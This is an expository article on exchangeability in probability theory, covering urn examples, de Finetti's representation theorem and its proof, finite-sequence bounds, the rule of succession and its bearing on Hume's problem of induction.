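Drawing a white ball without replacement can make a second white more probable. Suppose an urn holds four balls, and a person considers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 white balls equally probable. If the first ball drawn is white, its removal leaves fewer white balls in the urn, but drawing it is evidence that the urn held many to begin with. The second effect is larger, so the probability that the next ball is white rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

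Pólya's urn gave the same figure, and the probabilities match through all four draws. For both urns, every total from 0 to 4 whites has probability 1/5. The probabilities of the totals determine an exchangeable opinion, so the two opinions agree on the probability of every sequence. Zabell calculates the probability of white, black, white, white as 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5 = 1/20, which is also 1/5 divided equally among the four positions the black ball could take. Although one urn loses a ball at each draw and the other gains one, someone betting on the first four colours would quote the same prices for both.

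### Earlier versions of the idea

Mathematicians analysed exchangeable draws long before anyone identified exchangeability as a distinct property. Zabell recounts that in 1799 the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier worked out predictions for draws without replacement from an urn of unknown composition. A review of *A study of some early investigations into exchangeability* notes that A. A. Chuprov worked on finite exchangeable series from 1916.

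The Cambridge philosopher W. E. Johnson explicitly assumed this property in 1924, in the third volume of his *Logic*. His "Permutation-Postulate" makes all orders of a given set of results equally probable and allows any number of kinds of result, such as the six faces of a die. Writers on induction had long disputed whether observing nature is like drawing balls from an urn. Zabell thinks Johnson's postulate shows that the analogy holds "to the extent that the instances are judged exchangeable".

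Johnson combined this with a second postulate, that every possible set of totals is equally probable. For ten trials with two kinds of result, this gives each number of successes from 0 to 10 a probability of 1/11. That is a much more specific opinion than exchangeability, and Johnson soon looked for something more general. De Finetti left the probabilities of the totals to the person making the judgement. Exchangeability therefore covers both Pólya's urn and the urn with five balls of each colour, where each success makes the next less probable.

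The French mathematician Jules Haag defined exchangeable events in 1924, in a talk at a congress in Toronto, published four years later. De Finetti reached the idea independently and presented it at Bologna in 1928. He called such events "equivalent", and in 1933 he gave a talk in Bari whose title translates as "Stochastic independence and stochastic equivalence". The word was ambiguous, since people also call two events equivalent when neither can happen without the other. Cifarelli and Regazzini credit the replacement, "exchangeable", to either Pólya or the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, because de Finetti named both in his later writings. They also report that Haag had given an incomplete proof of the representation theorem, which connects exchangeable trials with mixtures of iid ones, and that de Finetti gave a rigorous proof.

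## De Finetti's representation theorem and its limits for short sequences

The person with the two-composition urn starts with an uncertain success rate, either 0.7 or 0.3, and therefore judges the draws exchangeable. De Finetti's representation theorem gives the converse. If a person judges trials exchangeable, and would still do so however long the series became, then their opinion is a mixture of iid assignments, even if they have never thought about an urn or a success rate.

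### Judgements that can be extended

An exchangeable judgement on N trials is *extendible* if the person can continue it to any larger number of trials and stay exchangeable. Barrett and Leifer (2018), in *The de Finetti theorem for test spaces*, express this as two conditions on a family of judgements, one for each length of series:

- For every n, the order of the results in the first n trials makes no difference to their probability.
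- The probabilities for n trials agree with those for n + 1 trials. For example, P(SF) must equal P(SFS) + P(SFF).

The second condition is that learning the length of the series must not reveal anything about its first results (Schwarz 2025, *De Finetti's Gambit*). A doctor meets this condition by quoting the same price for a bet that the first patient recovers and the second does not, whether the hospital plans to treat ten patients or ten thousand.

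The opinion about ten draws without replacement from an urn of five white and five black balls is not extendible. No eleventh trial, even one unrelated to the urn, can be added so that all eleven are exchangeable.

### What the theorem states

Suppose a person's judgement about a series of events is exchangeable and extendible. Then there is exactly one mixing distribution μ such that, for every n and r, any particular ordering of r successes in n trials has probability

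∫₀¹ θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ dμ(θ).

The integral averages the iid probability θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ over all success rates θ from 0 to 1, weighted by μ. If μ puts weight on only a few values of θ, the integral is a weighted sum, like the one for the two-composition urn. The same μ works for series of every length.

| Opinion about the draws | Mixing distribution μ | White, white, black |
|---|---|---|
| Five balls of each colour, with replacement | All the weight on 0.5 | 0.125 |
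| Seven or three white balls in ten, with replacement | Half on 0.7, half on 0.3 | 0.105 |
| Pólya's urn | Equal weight everywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.083 |
| Five balls of each colour, without replacement | None exists | 0.139 |

The row for Pólya's urn is surprising. The urn's contents change after every draw, and nobody chooses a success rate at the start. Yet someone betting on its colours should quote the same prices as someone who believes that a number θ was picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and that each draw was then decided by tossing a coin that lands heads (white) with probability θ. For white, white, black, the average of θ²(1 − θ) over the interval is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12, which matches the figure we found by multiplying fractions from the urn.

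The converse of the theorem is easy to prove. Iid assignments give the same probability to a sequence of results in any order and can be defined for any number of trials, so every mixture of them is exchangeable and extendible.

Poirier stresses that the existence of the prior is a conclusion of de Finetti's theorem. Textbooks on Bayesian statistics often assume it instead, along with the assumption that the trials are iid given θ. In the theorem, the person judges only observable events, and both the iid form and the weights μ follow from those judgements. Barrett and Leifer see this as the theorem's main value to someone who thinks all probabilities are opinions, because it lets such a person explain why it is legitimate to calculate as if there were an "unknown probability".

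### The proof

According to Kerns and Székely (2006) in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, de Finetti first showed that the trials in a finite exchangeable series behave like draws without replacement, and then let the number of trials grow. Schwarz gives a short proof along the same lines, and Kirsch (2018) gives another that needs little outside mathematics in *An elementary proof of de Finetti's Theorem*.

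Take a particular ordering of r successes in the first n trials, and call it A. We want its probability. Choose a number N larger than n, and consider the total number of successes in N trials, S_N. This total must be one of the numbers from 0 to N, so by the addition and multiplication laws

P(A) = Σ P(S_N = K) × P(A | S_N = K),

where the sum covers every K from 0 to N.

Next, suppose the person learns that the total is K. All orderings of K successes and N − K failures are still equally probable. The person is therefore in the same position as someone watching a thoroughly shuffled urn of N balls, K of them white, as the balls come out one at a time. The first n trials are n draws without replacement from this urn. To find P(A | S_N = K), we count the orderings of all N trials that begin with A and divide by the number of all orderings:

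C(N − n, K − r) / C(N, K).

If A is two successes in two trials, this comes to K/N × (K − 1)/(N − 1).

Every step so far is exact. The approximation comes from putting each ball back after it is drawn. Suppose half of the balls are white and we draw two. With replacement, the probability that both are white is 0.25 for any number of balls. Without replacement, it is 5/10 × 4/9 = 0.222 with 10 balls, 0.2475 with 100 and 0.24975 with 1,000, because removing one ball changes the proportions less in a larger urn.

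We need a limit on this error that holds for every K at once. Number the balls, and draw n times with replacement. If no ball turns up twice, the results are just like those of drawing without replacement. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of draws, and each pair picks the same ball with probability 1/N, so the probability of any repeat is at most

n(n − 1)/(2N).

The probability of any result therefore differs by at most this amount between the two methods of drawing. For ten draws from an urn of a million balls, the maximum is 0.000045.

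With replacement, the probability of A is θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ, where θ = K/N is the share of white balls. Replacing the exact probability in the sum with this one gives a mixture of iid assignments, with weight P(S_N = K) on the success rate K/N. The probability this mixture gives A differs from P(A) by at most n(n − 1)/(2N). We write μ_N for these weights.

Because the judgement is extendible, P(A) stays the same as N grows, while the error shrinks to zero. The mixtures with weights μ_N therefore converge to P(A).

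It remains to show that the weights μ_N converge as N grows. We have shown that the average of θⁿ under μ_N approaches qₙ, the probability that the first n trials all succeed. This holds for every n, so the average of any polynomial in θ also approaches a limit. Polynomials can approximate any continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1 as closely as we like, so the averages of all such functions approach limits too. By a standard theorem of analysis, exactly one distribution μ on the interval has these limits as its averages. Since θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ is itself a polynomial, its average under μ is exactly the probability of any particular sequence of n trials with r successes, which completes the proof.

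In Pólya's urn, every total from 0 to N is equally probable, so μ_N puts weight 1/(N + 1) on each of the rates 0, 1/N, 2/N, ..., 1. As N grows, these points fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly. In the two-composition urn, the weight concentrates around 0.3 and 0.7 as N grows.

### Why there is only one mixing distribution

If two mixing distributions assign the same probability to every series of results, they also give the same average for every power of θ, and the last step of the proof shows that they must then be identical. A person's full set of prices for bets on observable results therefore determines μ.

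The probabilities for a short series do not determine μ. The two-composition urn and a mixture with weight 0.08 on θ = 0, 0.84 on θ = 0.5 and 0.08 on θ = 1 both give probability 0.5 to white on one draw, 0.29 to two whites in a row and 0.185 to three. Those three numbers fix the probability of every sequence of three draws, so bets on three draws cannot distinguish the two opinions. They first differ over four whites in a row, which has probability 0.1241 for the two-composition urn and 0.1325 for the other mixture. Only the second opinion allows for an urn with no black balls.

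### Extendible trials never count against each other

If two trials each have probability p of success, their correlation is

ρ = (P(both succeed) − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

By the theorem, the opinion is a mixture, so the numerator is the variance of θ under μ, as it was for the urn with two compositions. A variance cannot be negative, so extendible exchangeable trials cannot be negatively correlated, and seeing one success never lowers the probability of another.

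A gambler who thinks black is "due" after a white therefore cannot hold an extendible exchangeable opinion. To stay coherent, he must think either that the order of the colours matters or that the series has to end, as it does when drawing cards from a pack without replacement.

Second, if extendible exchangeable events have a correlation of exactly zero, the variance of θ is zero, so μ has all its weight on a single value and the trials are iid. Events in general can be uncorrelated and still depend on one another in groups of three or more.

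De Finetti's theorem requires that an exchangeable series can be extended indefinitely. The three events from the earlier example, heads on the first toss, heads on the second, and the two tosses matching, are independent in pairs but not all together. They are also exchangeable, because all three occur with probability 1/4, and each of the three ways for exactly one to occur also has probability 1/4. By the theorem, they cannot belong to an endless exchangeable series, and even a fourth event cannot be added while keeping the series exchangeable. In the original three, it is impossible for exactly two to occur or for all to fail. In an exchangeable series of four, the same would have to hold for any three of the events. Only four successes satisfy this condition, so success would be certain on every trial.

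For a series of fixed length, some negative correlation is possible, and Kerns and Székely show how much. Count each success as 1 and each failure as 0, and let σ² be the variance of a single trial. The variance of the total over N trials is then

Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

This cannot be negative either, so ρ is at least −1/(N − 1). With ten trials the lowest possible correlation is −1/9, which is the correlation between draws without replacement from the urn of five white and five black balls. An eleventh trial would raise the limit to −1/10, so these ten draws cannot be extended to eleven exchangeable trials. As N grows, the limit rises towards zero, in agreement with the theorem.

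### Results other than success and failure

The theorem also holds for trials with more than two possible results. For rolls of a die, the single rate θ becomes a list of six probabilities, one for each face, and μ is a distribution over such lists. An extendible exchangeable judgement about the rolls is again a mixture of iid ones.

If the result can be any number, as with a person's height, a list is no longer enough, and μ has to weight entire probability distributions. De Finetti proved this version, and in 1955 Edwin Hewitt and Leonard Savage extended the theorem to much more general kinds of results. *Quantum de Finetti theorems for states and channels in any distance measure* (2026) describes the geometrical idea behind their proof. The iid assignments are the extreme points of the set of exchangeable judgements, meaning that they are not mixtures of any others in the set, and every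 other exchangeable judgement is a mixture of them.

Vovk (2025) notes in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences* that Hewitt and Savage knew of no kind of observation used in applied science that their result doesn't cover. Lester Dubins and David Freedman constructed an exception in 1979, but it requires a very unusual space of possible results.

### Two balls in an urn

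The theorem can fail when the sequence is finite. For example, suppose an urn holds one white and one black ball, and both are drawn without replacement. White-black and black-white each have probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable, but two whites or two blacks are impossible.

Suppose this opinion were a mixture of iid assignments. The probability of two whites would then be the average of θ² under μ, which is zero only if μ puts all its weight on θ = 0. The probability of two blacks, the average of (1 − θ)², must also be zero, which requires all the weight to be on θ = 1. No μ can meet both conditions, so the opinion is not such a mixture. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, trace the example to Diaconis (1977), in *Finite forms of de Finetti's theorem on exchangeability*.

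Such failures are common among opinions about two trials. We can describe any exchangeable opinion of this kind by the probability q₁ that a given trial succeeds and the probability q₂ that both do. The opinion is a mixture of iid assignments exactly when q₂ is at least q₁². If we plot all the coherent pairs (q₁, q₂), a third of the area lies below the curve q₂ = q₁².

The failures become smaller when the two trials belong to a longer exchangeable series. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2023), in *Connecting classical finite exchangeability to quantum theory and indistinguishability*, measure this with two rolls of a die. They add the probabilities of two ones and of two twos, then subtract the probability of a one followed by a two. If the rolls are iid, with probabilities θ₁ and θ₂ for these faces, the result is θ₁² + θ₂² − θ₁θ₂. This is never negative, so the result for a mixture of iid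 assignments can't be either.

For an exchangeable opinion about only two rolls, the figure can be as low as −0.5. This happens when the person is sure that one roll will show a one and the other a two, but does not know which will come first. If the opinion must also cover a third roll, the lowest possible figure is about −0.167, and it rises towards zero as the series gets longer.

### How long is long enough?

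De Finetti's theorem assumes an infinite sequence, but no hospital will treat infinitely many patients, and a doctor may reasonably decline to give an opinion about such a sequence. The theorem still holds approximately for the start of a long finite exchangeable sequence. Persi Diaconis and David Freedman bounded the error in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980).

They use the *variation distance* between two opinions, which is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to the same event. It is 0 if the opinions agree about everything and can never exceed 2. Suppose a person judges n trials exchangeable, each with c possible results. Diaconis and Freedman proved that the person's opinion about the first k trials lies within a variation distance of

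2ck/n

of some mixture of iid assignments. For trials that can only succeed or fail, c is 2 and the limit is 4k/n. If the number of possible results is infinite, the limit is k(k − 1)/n. They also give examples showing that neither rate can be improved.

A doctor judges the recoveries of 1,000 patients exchangeable and wants to bet on the first ten. The variation distance between the doctor's probabilities for those ten and some mixture of iid assignments is at most 4 × 10/1,000, or 0.04, so the mixture gives every event involving them a probability within 0.02 of the doctor's own. Using the mixture instead would change the price of a ticket that pays 100 euros if such an event occurs by at most 2 euros.

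| Length of the exchangeable series | Limit on the variation distance for the first 10 trials | Largest possible error on a 100-euro ticket |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 100 euros |
| 100 | 0.4 | 20 euros |
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 2 euros |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.20 euros |

With only 20 patients the bound is useless, because it is at least 2 and no two opinions can be further apart than that. The doctor therefore needs a series much longer than the part they want to bet on, but it can be finite.

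The proof's argument about numbered balls also gives the bound for infinitely many possible results. When n balls are drawn from N, replacing each ball after it is drawn changes the probability of any event by at most n(n − 1)/(2N). Doubling this gives the bound on variation distance, n(n − 1)/N. Diaconis and Freedman's other bound is stronger for long runs of trials with few possible results, because it grows in proportion to the number of trials rather than roughly with the square of that number.

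### Negative weights

Another way to rescue the formula for short series is to let some of the weights be negative. Kerns and Székely proved that every exchangeable judgement on a finite series, extendible or not, is then a mixture of iid assignments, with weights that still add up to 1. For the urn with one white and one black ball, they put weight −1/2 on θ = 0, weight 2 on θ = 1/2 and weight −1/2 on θ = 1. The weighted sums come out right:

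- two whites: 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 × 1 = 0
- white, then black: 2 × 1/4 = 1/2
- two blacks: 2 × 1/4 − 1/2 × 1 = 0.

However, the weights no longer describe anyone's opinion about θ. A probability of −1/2 would mean paying someone 50 euros to accept a ticket that pays them either 100 euros or nothing, which would be incoherent.

Signed weights also need checking for each length of series because, unlike ordinary weights, they can produce negative probabilities. If we apply the weights above to a third draw, the probability of three whites is 2 × 1/8 − 1/2 = −1/4. Benavoli and colleagues say that people do not use the signed version in practice because many sets of weights that add up to 1 produce negative probabilities for observable results.

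Kerns and Székely find uses for signed weights in Bayesian theory and in the physics of identical particles. But for an exact description of a short series, Zabell's lottery of urns is easier to understand and needs only ordinary probabilities. It is also the exact part of the proof, before N grows and drawing with replacement is substituted for drawing without replacement.

### Can data separate iid from exchangeability?

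Vovk compares the two assumptions from the viewpoint of a statistician who wants to test them. He treats them as hypotheses about the source of the data and de Finetti treated them as opinions, but the mathematics is the same.

To test the iid hypothesis at the 1% level, the statistician chooses in advance an event with probability at most 1% under every iid assignment, and rejects the hypothesis if that event occurs. In an infinite series, the representation theorem makes the event's probability under any exchangeable assignment an average of its iid probabilities, so it cannot exceed 1% either. The same event is therefore a valid 1% test of exchangeability, and a statistician who rejects iid must also reject exchangeability. Rejecting exchangeability also means rejecting iid, because every iid assignment is exchangeable.

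For example, suppose the first twenty trials alternate perfectly, starting with a success. Under an iid assignment, this sequence has probability θ¹⁰(1 − θ)¹⁰, which is less than one in a million whatever the value of θ. Anyone with an extendible exchangeable opinion must therefore give it a probability of less than one in a million. Someone who is certain that exactly ten of the twenty trials will succeed, and judges all the orderings equally probable, has an exchangeable opinion but gives this sequence a probability of about five in a million, so their opinion cannot be extended.

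If the number of observations is fixed, the two assumptions can come much further apart. Suppose somebody shuffles seven cards numbered from 1 to 7 and deals them all. A person who knows this judges the numbers exchangeable and is certain that all seven will be different. Now suppose the seven numbers were iid. The best chance of avoiding a repeat comes from making every number equally probable, which gives

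7/7 × 6/7 × 5/7 × 4/7 × 3/7 × 2/7 × 1/7 = 7!/7⁷,

or about 0.6%. A statistician testing at the 1% level would reject iid after seeing seven different numbers, but would have no reason to doubt exchangeability. For N cards the figure is N!/Nᴺ, and Vovk proves that no event can separate the two assumptions by a larger factor.

For trials that can only succeed or fail, the gap is much smaller. The most extreme event is an even split, or as near to one as N allows. A person may be certain that exactly half of the trials will succeed, yet judge all the orderings equally probable. If the trials are iid, this total is most probable when θ equals the proportion of successes.

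| Number of observations | All different: highest iid probability | Even split of successes and failures: highest iid probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | 0.6% | 29% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 25% |
| 20 | 0.000002% | 18% |
| 1,000 | less than 10⁻⁴³⁰ | 2.5% |

The two columns differ because an iid series of successes and failures only needs the right total. With θ at one half, the total usually falls within a few multiples of √N of N/2, so the middle total has a probability of roughly 1 in √N. For a series of all-different numbers, every draw must avoid a repeat, which becomes less likely with each draw, so the probability of such a series shrinks exponentially.

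The smaller gap between exchangeability and iid can still matter. Vovk points out that exactly 500 heads in 1,000 tosses is statistically significant evidence against iid at the usual 5% level, since no success rate gives that result a probability above 2.52%. But it is no evidence against exchangeability, because someone might have shuffled 500 heads and 500 tails into a random order.

Kolmogorov objected to basing probability on infinite sequences, since nobody observes one. Vovk replies that de Finetti's theorem still applies to finite data if the observer has not fixed the number of trials beforehand. For example, a hospital that records recoveries as patients arrive, with no set end date, has a potentially endless series, and its doctors can judge every possible continuation exchangeable. Someone dealing seven numbered cards cannot do this, because no cards are left after the seventh.

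## Predicting the next trial from the earlier ones

Seven of the first ten patients to take a new drug have recovered, and a doctor who judges the recoveries exchangeable wants to price a bet on the eleventh. The doctor can work out the price from opinions they held before anyone took the drug.

### A ratio of two probabilities

The *predictive probability* is the probability that the next trial succeeds, given the results so far. Write p(n, r) for the probability of one particular ordering of r successes in n trials. Exchangeability makes this number the same for every such ordering. By the multiplication law, the predictive probability after r successes in n trials is

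p(n + 1, r + 1) / p(n, r).

Suppose the doctor considers every total number of recoveries equally probable, for a group of any size. Seven recoveries among ten patients then have probability 1/11. They can occur in 120 equally probable orders, so each order has probability 1/1,320. Eight recoveries among eleven patients have probability 1/12 and can occur in 165 equally probable orders, so each order has probability 1/1,980. If seven of the first ten patients recover, the probability that the eleventh also recovers is 1/1,980 divided by 1/1,320, or about 0.67.

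A colleague who judges the recoveries independent, each with probability 0.5, divides the probability of the first ten results followed by a recovery (1/2,048) by the probability of the first ten results (1/1,024) and gets 0.5. The answer would have been the same after ten recoveries or none.

In 1937 de Finetti gave a formula that works for any exchangeable judgement, including one that cannot be extended to a longer series. Let s be the number of failures so far. The next trial will bring the total to either r or r + 1 successes in n + 1 trials. Let R be the ratio of the probabilities that the person gave to these two totals at the start:

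R = P(Sₙ₊₁ = r) / P(Sₙ₊₁ = r + 1).

If we divide the probability of each total equally among its orderings, the predictive probability comes to

(r + 1) / (r + 1 + (s + 1)R).

For the doctor, R is 1 and the formula gives 8/12. In two draws without replacement from an urn of five white and five black balls, the probability of exactly one white is 5/9 and the probability of two whites is 2/9, so R is 2.5 after a white first draw. The formula then gives 2/4.5, or 4/9, as we found earlier by counting the balls. De Finetti's formula therefore also covers cases in which past successes make another success less likely. Zabell points out that the English logician John Venn had used such cases to attack earlier rules of prediction.

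### Laplace's rule of succession

When R is 1, the formula becomes

(r + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the *rule of succession*, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century. He put equal weight on every success rate θ from 0 to 1, then divided the average of θʳ⁺¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ by the average of θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ.

In 1918 the English philosopher C. D. Broad repeated the analysis for balls drawn without replacement from a finite urn, with every composition equally probable. He got Laplace's answer, whatever the number of balls in the urn. Zabell explains this by exchangeability. Both set-ups make every total equally probable, so they lead to the same exchangeable opinion about draws from the urn. The doctor can therefore use the rule for a list of fifty patients without imagining an unknown success rate or an endless supply of patients.

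Laplace's sunrise example made the rule notorious. He took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. Critics have mocked the figure, but Zabell notes that they usually omit Laplace's next sentence, in which he said the odds are incomparably greater for someone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. The calculation is for a person who knows nothing about the sun except how often it has risen. Such a person would also have given the first sunrise a probability of 1/2, and few people hold an opinion like that about anything they can describe.

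### Starting from other opinions

A doctor who has seen similar drugs cure most patients may want to start at 0.8. The *beta distributions* are a convenient family of mixing distributions for such opinions. Beta(a, b), where a and b are positive numbers, weights each success rate θ in proportion to

θᵃ⁻¹(1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹.

Equal weight everywhere is beta(1, 1). After r successes and s failures, the person multiplies the weight on each θ by θʳ(1 − θ)ˢ, the probability of those results if θ is the success rate, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1. This turns beta(a, b) into beta(a + r, b + s). The predictive probability is the average of θ under the updated weights, as Serafino also explains, and the average of θ under beta(a, b) is a/(a + b). The prediction after r successes in n trials is therefore

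(r + a) / (n + a + b).

Pólya's urn gives the same formula without integrals. An urn that starts with a white balls and b black ones holds r + a white balls out of n + a + b after r whites in n draws. A doctor with the opinion beta(8, 2) initially gives a recovery probability 0.8 and behaves as if eight recoveries and two failures had already occurred. After seven recoveries in ten patients, the doctor's probability that the next patient recovers is 15/20, or 0.75.

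Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, notes that the two added numbers can also both be negative if the series is finite. With −5 for each, the formula becomes (5 − r)/(10 − n), the share of white balls left in the urn that began with five of each colour. The same formula therefore covers people who raise the probability of a success after seeing one and people who lower it.

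Trials with more possible results need a further assumption. W. E. Johnson, whose permutation postulate was an early form of exchangeability, proposed one in a paper that appeared after his death. For a die, it says that the probability of a six on the next throw depends only on the number of throws and the number of sixes so far, and not on how the other throws were divided among the other five faces. If the person also judges the throws exchangeable but not independent, and rules out no sequence, the probability of face i after it has come up nᵢ times in n throws is

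(nᵢ + αᵢ) / (n + α₁ + ... + α₆),

where the six numbers α describe the person's starting opinion. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap later built his inductive logic around this rule. Johnson's assumption can easily fail when some results resemble each other. Huttegger describes an example from the philosopher Brian Skyrms, a wheel of fortune on which a stop at one section makes a person expect more stops at the sections next to it. That person can still judge the spins exchangeable, but needs a more complicated mixing distribution.

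### Evidence does not correct the first opinion

The first doctor's price for the eleventh patient has risen from 0.50 to 0.67. In *La prévision*, de Finetti rejects the idea that the results corrected the doctor's first opinion.

Before the trial began, the doctor set a price of 0.50 for a ticket that pays 1 if the eleventh patient recovers. The doctor also set a price of 0.67 for the same ticket with a refund unless exactly seven of the first ten patients recovered. Once exactly seven have recovered, the refund no longer applies, and the doctor's probability that the eleventh patient will recover becomes 0.67. The doctor already held this conditional probability before the trial.

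The two prices never conflicted, since the unconditional price was the average of the conditional ones. Each possible number of recoveries among the first ten patients, from zero to ten, had probability 1/11, and the doctor's conditional prices ran from 1/12 after no recoveries to 11/12 after ten. The average of these eleven prices is 1/2. The doctor learned from the seven recoveries which conditional price to use, but they did not show that the average had been a mistake.

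By the same reasoning, the results do not refute the colleague who stays at 0.5, since that person named 0.5 for every refundable ticket.

### When predictions approach the observed frequency

The table shows what four people expect of the next trial if 70% of the trials so far have succeeded.

| Results so far | Beta(1, 1) | Beta(8, 2) | Beta(800, 200) | Certain that θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
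| None | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 7 successes in 10 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 70 in 100 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 700 in 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

After a hundred trials, the people who started at 0.50 and 0.80 with weak opinions nearly agree, at 71/102 and 78/110. The person with beta(800, 200) also started at 0.80 but needs far more evidence to move, because a and b together count as much as a thousand earlier trials. This person still reaches 0.71 after 7,000 successes in 10,000 trials.

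A person who is certain that θ is 0.5 judges the trials independent, so earlier results never change their prediction for the next one. Hintikka (1970), in *Unknown Probabilities, Bayesianism, and de Finetti's Representation Theorem*, calls the assumption of independence in such problems a "refusal to learn from experience" and thinks de Finetti was right to reject that assumption.

The other predictions converge because of the factor θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ, which is largest where θ equals the observed frequency and peaks more sharply as the number of trials grows. Seven successes in ten trials raise the weight on θ = 0.7 by a factor of about 2.3 relative to the weight on θ = 0.5. For 70 in 100 the factor is about 3,700, and for 700 in 1,000 it is more than 10³⁵. These factors soon outweigh the differences between people's starting weights, provided those weights are not zero.

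Suppose the observed frequency settles at a value f between 0 and 1. The predictive probability will approach f if the mixing distribution μ gives some weight to every interval around f, however narrow. All beta distributions meet this condition for every f.

Someone who is sure that an urn has either seven or three white balls in ten won't always predict the observed share of whites, even after many draws. If they draw from it a thousand times and get 550 whites, they will be almost certain that it has seven, and their probability of white on the next draw will be 0.70, well above the observed 0.55. More draws with the same share of whites would not bring that probability down. Given their initial belief, however, they would have been astonished to see 550 whites.

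In *La prévision*, de Finetti wrote, in the translation Hintikka quotes, that "a rich enough experience" always leads us to expect future frequencies close to those observed. "Always" is too strong without the condition on μ. With that condition, the claim explains how people with different opinions can come to agree without appealing to an objective probability. They only need to judge the same trials exchangeable and not rule out the frequency they go on to observe.

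According to Zabell, Henri Poincaré inspired this way of explaining agreement. Poincaré had shown that the results of spinning a roulette wheel have nearly equal probabilities under almost any opinion about how hard the croupier pushes. Similarly, in de Finetti's result, the details of the initial opinion hardly affect the prediction after a long enough series of trials.

### Laws without exceptions

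Predictions for many trials at once depend more heavily on μ. With equal weight on every θ, someone who has seen n successes and no failures gives the next m trials a probability of

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1)

of all succeeding. After ten successes in a row, the probability of eleven more is only 1/2. Zabell applies this formula to Laplace's sunrises and finds that 5,000 years of them give a probability of about 0.56 to a sunrise every day for the next 4,000 years. As m grows, the probability falls to zero, so no amount of evidence can make a law without exceptions even slightly probable.

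Laplace's English follower Augustus De Morgan accepted this result and held that no finite experience can make such a law probable. But equal weights rule out the law from the start, because they spread the total weight over infinitely many values of θ and leave none for θ = 1. The person is therefore certain, before any trial, that a failure will eventually occur.

The British scientist J. B. S. Haldane avoided this in 1932. In the version that Wagenmakers and colleagues set out, a person puts half the weight on θ = 1 and spreads the other half evenly from 0 to 1. After n successes without a failure, the probability that the law holds (θ = 1) is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 11/12 for n = 10. The probability of eleven more successes is then 11/12 + 1/12 × 1/2, which is about 0.96. The probability that the next trial fails drops from 1/12 under Laplace's rule to 1/144. If a failure occurs, the weight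 on θ = 1 falls to zero and the person goes back to Laplace's rule.

Haldane's opinion and Laplace's are both exchangeable, and after ten successes their predictions for the next trial differ by less than 0.08. Someone choosing between them has to decide whether an exceptionless law is possible, and exchangeability does not settle that question.

### Hume's problem

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked what reason we have to expect the future to resemble the past. Logic does not guarantee that it will, since we can describe without contradiction a world in which the sun does not rise tomorrow. The future has resembled the past so far, but that is evidence that it will do so tomorrow only if we already expect past patterns to continue.

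De Finetti wrote in *La prévision* that nobody can prove the principle of induction, and that one can only show how it follows from certain initial opinions that people naturally hold. For repeated trials, the initial opinion is exchangeability. A doctor who judges past and future recoveries exchangeable, and who has not ruled out the relevant success rates, must expect the future frequency of recovery to be close to the past one. Otherwise, the doctor's betting prices are incoherent.

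Zabell calls this a "coherence explanation of induction" and regards it as one of the few cases in which a deep philosophical problem has been solved by a direct approach. Earlier solutions depended on extra principles, such as John Stuart Mill's uniformity of nature and Laplace's equal probabilities for people who know nothing. De Finetti needs neither of these, nor does he need unknown chances or causes. His approach gives no single correct probability for the next trial, because people with different mixing distributions will give different ones. In Zabell's view, a critic must challenge either the idea that beliefs have probabilities or Hume's question, which is vague about how the future is supposed to resemble the past.

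This list leaves out a third target, the judgement of exchangeability. In *The subjective Bayesian answer to the problem of induction*, Schwarz asks why someone who has seen 100 ravens, all black, would be wrong to expect the next one to be white. Suppose this person initially gave a probability of 0.01 to 100 black ravens followed by a white one, and 0.001 to 101 black ravens. After seeing the 100 black ravens, they give white a probability of 0.01/0.011, or about 0.91, without breaking any law of probability.

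Exchangeability rules this opinion out. It would require the same probability of 0.01 for a single white raven in each of the 101 possible positions, and these probabilities add up to 1.01, more than the maximum of 1. The opinion can still be coherent, because coherence does not require exchangeability.

Schwarz also asks whether an opinion that expects past patterns to reverse must violate exchangeability. It need not if the series has a fixed length. Someone who is certain that exactly one of 101 ravens is white, but has no idea which, holds an exchangeable opinion and becomes certain after 100 black ravens that the last is white. This cannot happen if the judgement is extendible, because one success then never makes another less probable. But even someone with an extendible judgement may learn nothing from the ravens observed. Someone who gives equal probability to every sequence of black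 and white judges the ravens exchangeable, but treats each as the toss of a fair coin, so the probability that the next is black stays at 0.5 after any number of black ones.

### Does exchangeability assume a uniform world?

Someone who judges trials exchangeable treats future trials as interchangeable with past ones. A follower of Hume can object that this is just the belief that nature is uniform, in mathematical form, and that de Finetti has assumed what he needed to prove.

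Exchangeability does not exclude fifty recoveries followed by fifty failures. But a doctor who considers every total number of recoveries equally probable gives that sequence a probability of less than one in 10³⁰, and so is practically certain, before seeing any results, that it will not occur.

De Finetti never offered exchangeability as a fact about nature. Huttegger describes the resulting justification as relative. People are right to use the rule of succession if they accept the assumptions behind it, and inconsistent if they use the rule but deny those assumptions. This gives someone who rejects exchangeability no reason to adopt it, but the assumption is much easier to examine than "nature is uniform". For example, a doctor who learns that the hospital will change supplier after the fiftieth patient can see at once that the order of results may now matter.

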